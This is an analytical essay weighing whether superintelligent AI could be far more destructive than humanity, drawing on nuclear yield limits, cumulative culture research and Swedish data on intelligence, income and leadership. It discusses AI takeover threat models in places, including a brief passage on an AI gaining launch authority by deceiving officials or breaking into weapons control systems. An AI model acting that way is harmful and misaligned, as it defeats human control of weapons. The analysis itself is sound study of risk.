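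Civilians have been spared mainly because nobody has used nuclear weapons again since 1945. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people by the end of that year, while the Second World War killed more than 60 million in total. Nielsen notes that 81 years have passed without another nuclear attack, although existing warheads could destroy every city of more than 100,000 people. He also notes that on at least two occasions a single person, Vasili Arkhipov or Stanislav Petrov, may have prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange. Because the record may have depended on individual decisions, it is weak evidence that nuclear weapons will remain unused.

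The largest yields have since fallen. The B-41 was in American service from 1961 to 1976, while the B83, the most powerful American bomb of recent decades, yields about 1.2 megatons. More accurate delivery made huge explosions unnecessary, and several smaller bombs destroy a larger area than one big bomb with the same total yield. Twenty-five one-megaton bombs, aimed at separate places, destroy nearly three times the area that one 25-megaton bomb does. Governments also cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Physicists know more about nuclear explosions than they did in 1961, but the biggest bomb a state could use today is much smaller than the biggest one then.

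### The energy left in matter

Physics sets an upper limit on how much energy a bomb of a given weight can release. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms. Fission splits heavy nuclei and fusion joins light ones, and both turn a small part of the fuel's mass into energy. According to Einstein's equation E = mc², where c is the speed of light, fully converting one kilogram of mass yields about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules.

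| Process | Energy per kilogram of fuel | Equivalent in TNT | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding TNT | 4.2 × 10⁶ joules | 1 kilogram | |
| Complete fission of uranium-235 | 8.2 × 10¹³ joules | about 20 kilotons | 20 million times |
| Complete fusion of deuterium and tritium | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ joules | about 80 kilotons | 4 times |
| Complete conversion of matter | 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules | about 21 megatons | 270 times |

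Most of the possible increase in energy released per kilogram has already happened. Fission releases more than seven orders of magnitude more than TNT, while fusion is only two to three orders below the absolute maximum. Real bombs fall short of the fusion figure because they also carry casings, triggers and fuel that does not react. The B-41, which weighed nearly five tonnes, released about 5 kilotons per kilogram of bomb. A perfect weapon could improve on that by a factor of about 4,000, or between three and four orders of magnitude.

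The last two or three orders of magnitude also require antimatter, which annihilates ordinary matter on contact. Antimatter has no known natural supply that anyone could mine, and laboratories make it only a few particles at a time. Because energy is conserved, making it takes at least as much energy as it later releases. A far more intelligent designer might make it more efficiently but could not reduce the energy required below that minimum. States also have little military reason to try, since they have already given up bombs larger than they needed.

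The energy limit applies only to weapons that destroy by releasing energy. A contagious disease draws its energy from the people it infects, so a tiny amount of a pathogen can in principle do vast harm. But another limit applies to every weapon.

### The population bound

Weapons can kill at most everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people, and one estimate of the deaths from a large nuclear war is already most of that number. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) made the estimate in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection*. In their scenarios, burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, where it blocks sunlight for years. They modeled how the resulting cooling would affect crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people each country could feed if international food trade stopped.

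By one estimate, a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere would kill more than 5 billion people, nearly all through famine. The explosions themselves would kill about 360 million. The famine figure depends heavily on the amount of soot, and other modellers expect much less of it to rise that high. It also depends on how well survivors could find other food and whether governments would stop trading food, as the estimate assumes.

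The bound holds even if the critics are right. Killing everyone would mean about 1.7 times the 5 billion deaths that Xia and colleagues project, and ten times their figure would be 50 billion, far more people than are alive. If there were no famine and only the explosions killed people, killing everyone would mean about 23 times as many deaths, which is still less than one and a half orders of magnitude.

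Measured against definitions of global catastrophe, destructive capacity also has little room left to grow. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, set the threshold at one million deaths across several regions, within a period of minutes to several years. The death of everyone alive would exceed that threshold by slightly less than four orders of magnitude, and a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would fall short of that maximum by only about a fifth of an order of magnitude.

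If the projected famine is roughly right, "orders of magnitude more destructive than humans" therefore cannot mean that many times more deaths than humanity could already cause. It could still mean more deaths than one unaided person could cause. A lone attacker with a firearm kills tens of people in the worst cases, about eight orders of magnitude fewer than the world's population. Switching from the individual to the species partway through an argument can make the room for growth look much larger than it is. One way around the limit is to count people who would otherwise have been born. Extinction would then be far worse than the death of 5 billion, because it would also prevent every later generation. But counting them changes how bad the outcome would be without increasing the number of people a weapon can kill.

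Most of the remaining room for growth in destructive capacity is in cost, speed, certainty and the number of people needed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an arsenal able to kill 5 billion people costs a trillion dollars. A weapon that could kill as many people for a million dollars would be a million times cheaper. The number of people needed would fall by a factor of 100,000 if one person could do the work of the Manhattan Project's hundred thousand. Missiles already cross the world in under an hour, so there is more time to save in preparation than in delivery. Developing a weapon in a week instead of ten years would be about 500 times faster.

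Certainty is the chance that an attempt succeeds. An attacker with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing 5 billion people has an expected death toll of 500,000. If better planning made success certain, the expected toll would rise 10,000-fold, but the worst possible outcome would not change.

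## Individual intelligence or accumulated knowledge as the source of human power

Premise 2 is that human intelligence explains why humans can destroy so much more than other animals. A problem for this premise is that human skulls from about 200,000 years ago held brains roughly as large as modern ones, yet nearly all the growth in destructive capacity came in the last few thousand years, most of it after 1850. If brains hardly changed while destructive capacity grew, something else must have changed.

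### The timing objection

David Chapman, a writer who used to work in AI research, objects in *Better without AI* (2023) that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power, he says, began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. He attributes them to cultural evolution (gradual change in what people learn from one another) rather than to a rise in innate intelligence, and he thinks the industrial revolution almost certainly did not result from such a rise either. Vinding similarly argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) that the great leap in human understanding came long after human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees and is still accelerating. He attributes the leap at least as much to cultural evolution as to biology.

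Chapman exaggerates how weak early humans were. According to *The origins of power dynamics, or why chimps can't play baseball*, *Homo erectus* could kill from a distance two million years ago, probably by throwing rocks, and a wooden spear found at Clacton in England is about 400,000 years old. Next Big Idea Club's *How Humans Became the Most Physically Powerful Species* describes how hunter-gatherers spread across the continents with spear throwers, slings and bows before farming began. No chimpanzee has done anything comparable. But these gains were small compared with the later advance from swords to hydrogen bombs.

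We also can't be sure that innate intelligence stayed the same. Discover's *What Is the Difference Between Early Modern Humans and Ancient Humans?* describes early modern humans as genetically "more or less" the same as people today, which leaves room for small differences. *The Unstoppable Human Species* warns that researchers have trouble measuring cognitive differences among living humans, let alone extinct ones. This uncertainty doesn't help premise 2 much, because an undetected change in the brain 50,000 years ago might help explain cave painting but would not explain why artillery improved so quickly after 1850.

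A better reply is that a constant cause can produce growth that looks sudden. Suppose, with invented figures, that people's useful knowledge grows by 1 percent every century, and that this rate depends only on their brains, which don't change. After 200,000 years they would have about 440 million times as much knowledge as they started with, and they would have gained half of it in the last 7,000 years. Someone who looked only at the dates might wrongly conclude that something new happened 7,000 years ago.

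This reply works only in part. Steady compounding adds the same number of orders of magnitude in every period of equal length, but Dupuy's index added them much faster after 1850 than before, so the rate of growth must have risen too. One likely reason is that the world's population, and with it the number of people who could make discoveries, grew from a few million at the end of the last ice age to 8.3 billion now. Another is that writing, printing and universities made it easier to build on other people's work.

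### Cumulative culture

The main rival to individual intelligence as an explanation for human power is cumulative culture, which is the knowledge, tools and institutions that each generation inherits and adds to. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans are not especially good at solving survival problems alone, and succeed by copying solutions that built up over many generations.

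One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solid parts for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness. A clever cook who experimented might therefore drop the other steps and poison her family over years. Following the traditional method is safer than relying on the cook's reasoning, even if nobody who uses the method knows why it works.

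Stranded explorers provide a rough natural experiment, because they were presumably as intelligent as the local people but lacked their inherited knowledge. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich discuss one case in *The Cultural Niche* (2011). In 1846 ice trapped John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. Franklin had well-equipped crews and had brought food for three years, but all 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903 with a crew of six. He learned from the Inuit how to make skin clothing and drive dog sleds, and his expedition survived.

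Henrich also describes the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but apparently did not prepare it the way the Yandruwandha did. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, which may be why the men grew weaker no matter how much they ate. Both leaders died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

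A lack of local knowledge may not fully explain the deaths of Franklin's crew. His party was much larger than the groups in which Inuit hunted, and the island might not have fed 129 people whatever they knew. Disease also weakened the crew. Even so, these cases are good evidence that ordinary human intelligence cannot replace generations of local knowledge within a few months, though they don't show how a much greater intelligence would have managed.

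### Population size and the loss of tools

If power comes from shared knowledge, a small, isolated society should have trouble keeping it. Henrich argued in a 2004 paper that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. They made no bone tools, although their ancestors had, and they had stopped eating fish several thousand years earlier.

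Henrich explained these losses with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but by luck or insight a few are better. The average skill of the group changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of people who learn from one another, α measures how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, and β measures how much learners vary. A larger group produces more lucky successes for the next generation to copy. Skill holds steady when N equals e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines in any smaller group. If α is seven times β, the group needs about 620 people. If the skill is harder to copy, so that α is nine times β, the group needs about 4,500.

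Critics dispute both the model and the history. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that Tasmanian tools may have been adequate for Tasmanian conditions. Some archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians stopped eating fish because seals and shellfish provided more food for the effort. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Krist Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) found only weak evidence for a general link between population size and technology.

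Kline and Boyd (2010) found some evidence on the other side when they compared fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies at about the time of European contact. Societies with more people generally had more kinds of tool. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds, while Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71. But ten societies is a small sample, and some did not fit the trend. The Trobriand Islands, for example, had 8,000 people and only 19 kinds of tool.

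Premise 2 doesn't depend on who is right about Tasmania, because no single person could rediscover modern physics and metallurgy in one lifetime. The model is still useful because it lets individual ability and population size partly substitute for each other. If α is nine times β and learners then become accurate enough to halve α, the population needed to keep the skill falls from about 4,500 to about 50. Individual ability still matters even if human power comes from culture, because it affects how well people learn and how often they improve on what they learned.

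### Tests on children and apes

If cumulative culture made humans powerful, humans should have some mental ability that lets them accumulate it. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) looked for this ability by giving the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but could not read and had not been to school. The apes lived in sanctuaries and had grown up in close contact with people.

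The researchers compared two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should outperform the apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, the children should lead mainly on social tasks. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward and comparing quantities, and the social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a solution to a problem.

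| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding other minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children got about twice as many social tasks right. The widest gap was in social learning. On a task that required using a stick to reach a reward, 74 percent of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23 percent of the children.

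The scores for causality were equal overall, but not on every task. Children did better than both kinds of ape when they had to judge a cause before acting, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues therefore considered another explanation, that humans have a special ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. That ability would help in physics as well as conversation, and it sounds much more like intelligence in the ordinary sense.

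The subjects' ages also matter, because the children were toddlers while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of schooling from that of slower brain development. The experimenters were human, which may have helped the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant difference in apes' performance when they interacted with their own species instead of humans.

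They also mention that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. They take this as a sign that living in human culture favours social skills, but it is also evidence against explaining human power by social skill alone. Dogs have lived with people for thousands of years without accumulating any technology. They lack hands and language, but they probably also lack the reasoning needed to improve a copied technique.

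The experiment is good evidence against the version of premise 2 in which humans became powerful because they reason better than apes about everything. It is weaker evidence against the premise itself, because learning from other people is also cognitive work. If humans became powerful because they were much better at it, then a form of intelligence did explain their power, though one that brings great power only when there are other people to learn from.

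### The factor of a hundred thousand

Grace uses two imaginary people to show what this means for AI. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is a person of average ability in the United States today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture and electronics. Much of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than from his own. Bob can also coordinate with strangers through banks and instant messaging, whereas Alice's best opportunity to coordinate might be an occasional meeting of several tribes.

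Grace therefore argues that we should not expect a machine as intelligent as one human to have the power of humanity. Human-level intelligence without a society gets its owner "nearly nothing". A machine twice as intelligent as any person would get a somewhat larger share of the technology that everyone can already buy, but not technology twice as good, because one individual adds almost nothing to the total.

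Her other example is the Manhattan Project, which employed a hundred thousand workers. John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, joined the project, and it still took years. She argues that if a hundred thousand people need several years to make a new weapon, anyone who expects an entity somewhat smarter than one person to make a better one is wrong "by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

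That figure includes other kinds of work besides thinking. Most of the workers built or ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, employed several thousand people, and not all of them were scientists. So the project's combined thinking was probably a few thousand times one person's. That is still a far larger difference than "somewhat smarter" suggests, and even a better thinker would have needed the plants.

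Grace allows for exceptions. A single superhuman system might get far ahead in a field that depends on its few most capable people, or in one where few people work. Some of the most dangerous fields may be small. For instance, most countries have agreed not to develop biological weapons, so many fewer people have worked on improving them than on improving batteries. An inventor in a neglected field has fewer competitors and may still find easy discoveries to make.

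### Humans who also have AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the idea of superintelligence by arguing that modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors, because of inherited tools and knowledge rather than any biological difference. They regard AI as another such tool and say its effects depend on power, not intelligence. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help.

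Grace makes a similar point about art. A system that produces pictures quickly would have been far ahead of any artist in 2015, but hardly ahead of an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator. A forecast that compares a future machine with today's humans will therefore overestimate the machine's lead.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that their claim is "approximately true by construction". If the unit of comparison is a human plus AI, every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the human. The reply gives the example of protein structure prediction, where accuracy was stuck at about 40 percent until AlphaFold, an AI system made by Google DeepMind, raised it to about 90 percent. People built and use AlphaFold, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's accounting the advance would belong to humans with AI, however little of the prediction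 a human did.

Chess shows how a partnership between humans and computers can become one-sided. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games in which a human and a computer played as a team, and until at least 2017 he maintained that such teams could beat the strongest computer alone. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human had stopped contributing anything by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human chess player can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to speed. In areas such as forecasting and persuasion, they think chance limits what anyone can achieve and humans are already close to that limit, so they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than humans who use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* regards these predictions as already false or soon to be.

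The right comparison depends on the question. In a conflict between an AI system and humanity, people would have AI tools of their own, so the system should be compared with people who have those tools. But if a person using AI can design a weapon that nobody could design before, the total capacity to destroy has grown, whether the design is credited to the person or the AI.

### A minimum level of intelligence for culture

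Supporters of premise 2 can accept most of this and reply that culture requires intelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* asks how humans developed technology, if not through intelligence. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to accumulate knowledge. They pass on some techniques, such as cracking nuts with stones, but have built very little on them. The apes in the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues had lived among people for years, yet they copied a demonstrated solution in only about a tenth of the trials.

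This seems to weaken the timing objection. Human brains stayed roughly the same for 200,000 years, but unlike chimpanzee brains, they could support culture. The long delay before humans became powerful therefore doesn't show that their intelligence was irrelevant to that power.

Culture may also have changed how well people think. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of the mental skills that distinguish humans from apes. Someone who has learned to write and do algebra can solve problems that an equally gifted Stone Age hunter could not. So if intelligence means ability at cognitive work, human intelligence probably rose along with human power, even though brains did not change. This weakens Chapman's objection, which concerns only innate intelligence, but it also makes cause and effect hard to separate, because better thinking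 and new knowledge each contributed to the other.

Vinding uses this point against the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees can hardly understand human politics or science, but humans have concepts, such as those of physics and computation, that could help them understand something about any possible intelligence. That would make humans less helpless than the comparison implies. But someone can understand an opponent in general terms and still be unable to stop it, just as a chess player can know exactly how a computer chooses its moves and still lose every game.

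### Machines that inherit and copy

Developers train current AI systems on a large part of what people have written, so unlike Alice, these systems start with more recorded knowledge than any human could read. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than humans at extracting information from this record and at coordinating with one another. She therefore thinks her argument may make little difference to the final outcome. However, she adds that some knowledge is not in the record, because people acquire it by copying habits or because it exists only in the design of a factory.

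Accumulated human knowledge gives a machine no advantage over humanity as a whole, since people have it too. To gain one, the machine has to discover things that others don't know and keep them to itself. Grace doubts that a moderately superhuman system would do this. Households sell their labour and buy what they need instead of trying to build up a private science, and she sees no reason for such a system to behave differently. But states do keep some knowledge secret, especially about weapons. The secret Manhattan Project gave the United States a weapon that no other country had for four years.

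The more important difference is that AI systems can be copied in large numbers. Training one human scientist takes more than twenty years. Once developers have trained an AI system, they can run as many copies as their computers allow, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes a hypothetical million von Neumanns working together at machine speed. Grace accepts the principle. Her argument is about a small number of superhuman systems, and she says it does not rule out great progress by a set of systems that are together more capable than a large number of people.

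In Henrich's model, a million copies would preserve knowledge better than a million people but might improve on it less. A copied file is identical to the original, so nothing is lost between teacher and learner, and α is zero. Progress in the model also depends on variation, though, and exact copies may all miss the same idea. If β is also close to zero, the group keeps everything it knows but hardly improves. Developers could add variety by giving the copies different tasks, information or training. Henrich designed the model for people who make tools by hand, so it offers only a possible reason why a million copies might achieve less than a million different scientists, and it can't be used to measure the difference.

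### A society's worth of cognitive work

The evidence about culture refutes premise 2 if the premise means that each human's intelligence explains humanity's power. Franklin's crew and Grace's Alice had human intelligence but very little power. The premise still stands if it means that humanity's power is explained by a great deal of cognitive work by many people who could learn from one another. That work required intelligence, but also large populations and time.

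This raises the threshold in the argument about AI. To reach the level that made humanity dangerous, a system would have to match the cognitive work of a society, not just slightly surpass the best human. UNESCO counted almost nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018, and their output is a rough measure of how much thinking goes into new technology each year. Doing that much thinking would take about nine million copies of a system as able as an average researcher if they ran at human speed, or about 900 if they ran at ten thousand times human speed, as MIRI assumes.

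The objection therefore affects some versions of the argument much more than others. Russell moves from human intelligence to entities with superhuman intelligence in a single sentence, without saying whether there would be one such entity or a million. MIRI imagines a nation of scientists, so its version already meets the higher threshold if such a nation is possible.

The threshold is also lower for weapons that already exist. People have already done the thinking needed to invent them and have published some of the results. A system that could find, understand and explain those results might make an attacker more dangerous without discovering anything new, because an attack would require fewer skilled people.

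## Whether more intelligent people hold more power

People in the same society inherit much the same knowledge, so comparing them helps show what individual intelligence adds. If intelligence were the main source of power, the most intelligent people in a country should run it and own most of it. Grace thinks they clearly don't. She says people with an IQ of 130 earn only somewhat more than average, elected representatives are only somewhat more intelligent than the public, and Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world".

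She also suspects that showing off intelligence brings greater rewards than using it to make decisions. Writers, comedians and songwriters sometimes become very successful by impressing an audience, while scientists and engineers less often become extremely rich and famous. She admits that this may only reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few winners.

### Income and wealth

Grace estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone with an average IQ. This matches the $202 to $616 of extra yearly income per IQ point reported in *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), an Ohio State University press release about research by Jay Zagorsky. He took 7,403 Americans whom a national survey had followed since 1979, and compared their scores on a military aptitude test with their finances in 2004. The abstract of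 Zagorsky's *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (2007) gives $234 to $616 per point, so the lower figure for 30 points should be about $7,000.

Zagorsky's estimates hold various other factors constant. If education is one of them, the estimates leave out whatever intelligence adds to income by helping people get more education. A simple correlation holds nothing constant, so it includes this effect. It is 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relation and 1 when they rise together in a perfectly straight line. A Macmillan psychology textbook gives the correlation between intelligence and later income in Zagorsky's data as 0.30. RIOT IQ's *Does High IQ Actually Correlate With Higher Salary After Age 30?* (2026), a page from a company that sells IQ tests, reports 0.23 from a 2007 analysis that pooled many studies. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the two quantities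 have in common, so intelligence accounts for between 5 and 9 percent of the variation in income.

Wealth may be a better measure of power than income, and Zagorsky found no strong relationship between wealth and intelligence. Even among people with IQs above 125, 11 percent occasionally missed payments. But his sample of 7,403 people would on average include fewer than one from the richest 0.01 percent, so the study can't show whether the very richest are unusually intelligent.

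A larger study, *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), looked more closely at high earners using the conscription test scores of 59,000 Swedish men. Overall, higher scores were strongly associated with higher earnings. Above €60,000 a year, however, average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, roughly the 84th percentile. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige among occupations such as doctor, judge and member of parliament were also unrelated to ability.

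The University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that the research covered only the cognitive skills of men in Sweden. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports the opposite pattern, in which earnings rise more steeply with ability near the top. That result holds whether one averages earnings at each level of ability or ability at each level of earnings. More intelligent people earn more on average, but it is unclear whether the benefit of extra intelligence shrinks or grows among the highest earners.

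### Politicians and chief executives

Sweden used to test nearly all young men for military service, so researchers can look up how men who later became politicians or executives scored at about 18. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, did this for local and national politicians. The average mayor scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and the average member of parliament 0.84. These scores are at about the 75th and 80th percentiles, which fits Grace's description of politicians' intelligence as "a slightly shifted curve".

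Intelligence, or something closely related to it, seems to help people win office. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected Swedish politicians with their siblings, to test whether politicians score well merely because rich families produce both high scores and political careers. The gap in cognitive scores was still 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and the whole population. Average scores also rose from unsuccessful candidates to elected councillors, and again to mayors and members of parliament. But the ranking by intelligence does not quite match the ranking by power. Mayors scored slightly lower than members of parliament, although Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member.

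Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied 1.3 million Swedish men, of whom about 26,000 ran companies between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company, one with assets of more than about $1.3 billion, was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability. He was in the top 8 percent for "noncognitive ability", a psychologist's rating of qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. His pay was in the top 0.1 percent.

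High intelligence still made a man much more likely to run a large company. About 17 percent of large-company chief executives had the highest possible cognitive score, compared with about 4 percent of all men, so men with that score were about five times as likely as other men to hold the job, though very few did. When Adams and colleagues combined cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height, they found more than a hundred times as many men in other corporate management jobs who scored higher than the median large-company chief executive. The three traits together explained only about a tenth of these chief executives' extra pay.

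### Intelligence and long-range strategy

Computer scientists Barak and Edelman suggest why leaders are not more intelligent. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), they argue that the ability to process information helps less as plans reach further into the future. A weather model easily beats rules of thumb a few days ahead, but small uncertainties grow until the best model does no better than a guess based on past averages. They think company and national strategy has the same problem, because it depends on many people whose behaviour is hard to predict.

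They distinguish such strategies from short-term work, which someone can judge on its own merits as soon as it is finished. A bridge design or a program is short-term work in this sense, even if it takes years. They expect AI to surpass humans at much of this work, including software engineering, hacking and parts of scientific discovery. But they doubt that an AI chief executive would do much better than a human one with AI engineers and advisers.

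Their evidence includes these average scores from Dal Bó and colleagues. The scale runs from 1 to 9, and each point is half a standard deviation.

| Occupation (Swedish men) | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
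| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Doctors outscore every group of leaders in the table, although chief executives of large companies earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if rapid information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scores. They doubt that companies would do better with more intelligent chief executives, because they think companies paying such high salaries would already have hired them.

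The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Medical schools select students largely by academic results, so doctors would score highly even if medicine didn't require more intelligence than running a company. Among chief executives, average scores rise with company size, which Barak and Edelman's theory gives no reason to expect if larger companies need longer plans and involve more people.

The 0.1 percent test is also too strict. Suppose intelligence and income correlate at 0.30 at every level. A man in the top 0.1 percent for income is at least 3.1 standard deviations above average, so at that threshold his expected intelligence is 0.30 × 3.1, or 0.93 standard deviations above average. That puts him in the top 18 percent, almost exactly where Adams and colleagues found the median large-company chief executive. The match is partly luck, because the correlation is American and the calculation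 assumes normal distributions. But the calculation shows that leaders can fall far short of the top 0.1 percent even if extra intelligence helps at every level.

The weather analogy is more persuasive, because no amount of intelligence can produce a forecast that depends on information nobody has. But a strategist can revise a plan as events unfold, so an agent that noticed changes sooner and replanned faster might gain a large advantage without predicting anything years ahead.

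Even if Barak and Edelman are right, their argument implies tighter limits on an AI's ability to govern than on its ability to destroy. Designing a weapon is short-term work by their definition if someone can test the design. They explicitly set aside the risk that people will use AI to develop more lethal weapons.

### Authority and trust

Patel attributes power mainly to authority and trust because they get many people to work together. Donald Trump, for example, has power because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and it gives its president authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about where power comes from because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning.

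His guess that extreme power correlates even less with abstract reasoning than with height does not hold for Swedish chief executives. The median chief executive of a large Swedish company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability but only the top 26 percent for height. The guess could still be right for heads of state, who have far more destructive capacity than any executive.

Authority matters most for weapons that already exist. A president can order a nuclear strike without understanding fission, and a physicist's expertise gives them no power to order one. An AI system that was brilliant at physics would also be unable to launch a strike unless it gained authority, deceived someone who had it or broke into the systems that control the weapons.

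Patel thinks intelligence matters much more for societies than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. But Britain had many people like him, and their inventions helped it build a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a country's average IQ predicts its success much better than a person's IQ predicts their income, because intelligent people benefit their neighbours by cooperating, saving and building things together.

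Critics of the national IQ figures object that some come from small or unrepresentative samples, and that tests developed in one culture may not measure the same ability in another. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since rich countries can afford better schools, nutrition and health care, which can raise test scores. Trevithick's story doesn't depend on these figures, but it is a single example, and Britain also had coal, capital and a powerful navy.

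Patel concludes that the likely outcome is companies run by AI outcompeting others in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI outthinking everyone. A reader replied that this should reassure nobody, because a single AI that can copy itself is already a collective. But the copies would still need people's trust, or some way to do without it.

### Extending the human range

A common objection to all these data is that humans are too similar for the effect of intelligence to show. Statisticians call this range restriction. For example, a university that admits only applicants with high test scores may find that the scores hardly predict its students' grades, even if they would predict grades well among all applicants. The standard correction is

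r' = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the narrow group, u is the ratio of the broad group's spread to the narrow group's, and r' is the estimated correlation in the broad group. If intelligence and power correlate at 0.25 among humans, and including machines makes the spread of intelligence ten times wider, r' is about 0.93.

A correlation of 0.25 means that intelligence accounts for one sixteenth (0.25 squared) of the variation in power among humans, or one part against fifteen for everything else. If the spread of intelligence were ten times wider, its part would be a hundred times larger, while the other fifteen would stay the same. Intelligence would then account for 100 parts out of 115, or 87 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.93 (the square root of 0.87).

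The formula assumes that the same straight line continues beyond the observed range. A university can check this by admitting some applicants with low scores, but nobody can yet check it for agents far more intelligent than any human. Premise 3 is the claim that the relation continues, so a correction that assumes this cannot be evidence for the premise.

It also assumes that variation from other causes stays the same. But an AI might differ from humans far more than humans differ from one another in money, legal rights and how much people trust it. If variation from these causes also became ten times wider, the correlation would remain 0.25.

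A correlation of 0.93 would not necessarily mean that high intelligence brings great power either, because a correlation measures how closely power follows intelligence, not how much power increases with it. At Zagorsky's highest estimate of $616 per IQ point, someone ten standard deviations (150 points) above average would earn about $92,000 a year more than average, which would not make them a threat to humanity. For a superintelligent machine to become enormously powerful, power would have to rise much more steeply with intelligence somewhere above the human range.

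The human data are therefore good evidence that being somewhat more intelligent than others in the same society brings only a modest advantage in earning money and winning political office. They cannot show what happens far above the human range. They also don't measure destructive capacity, and someone may be able to design a weapon without a high income or political office.

Yudkowsky objects that studies like these define intelligence too narrowly. He argues that charisma and political skill also come from the brain, and that no chimpanzee has become a chief executive. The Swedish data partly test this, because the noncognitive rating covers some of the qualities he has in mind. It predicted who became a chief executive better than the cognitive score did, which supports him. But even with both scores and height, Adams and colleagues could explain little of executives' pay. The rating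 came from a short interview at 18, which may be a poor measure of political talent, and it included emotional stability and persistence, which are not obviously cognitive abilities. Counting every trait that brings power as intelligence would also make the claim that intelligence brings power circular again.

Yudkowsky also regards the range from the least intelligent human to Einstein as tiny compared with the range of possible minds. Grace offers chess as a counterexample, because human players vary enormously in strength. A player rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale should score about ten times as much as the opponent. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, and the gap between amateur and random play at between 400 and 2,800, a range based on guesses from an online forum. Chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not match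 the world champion until 1997.

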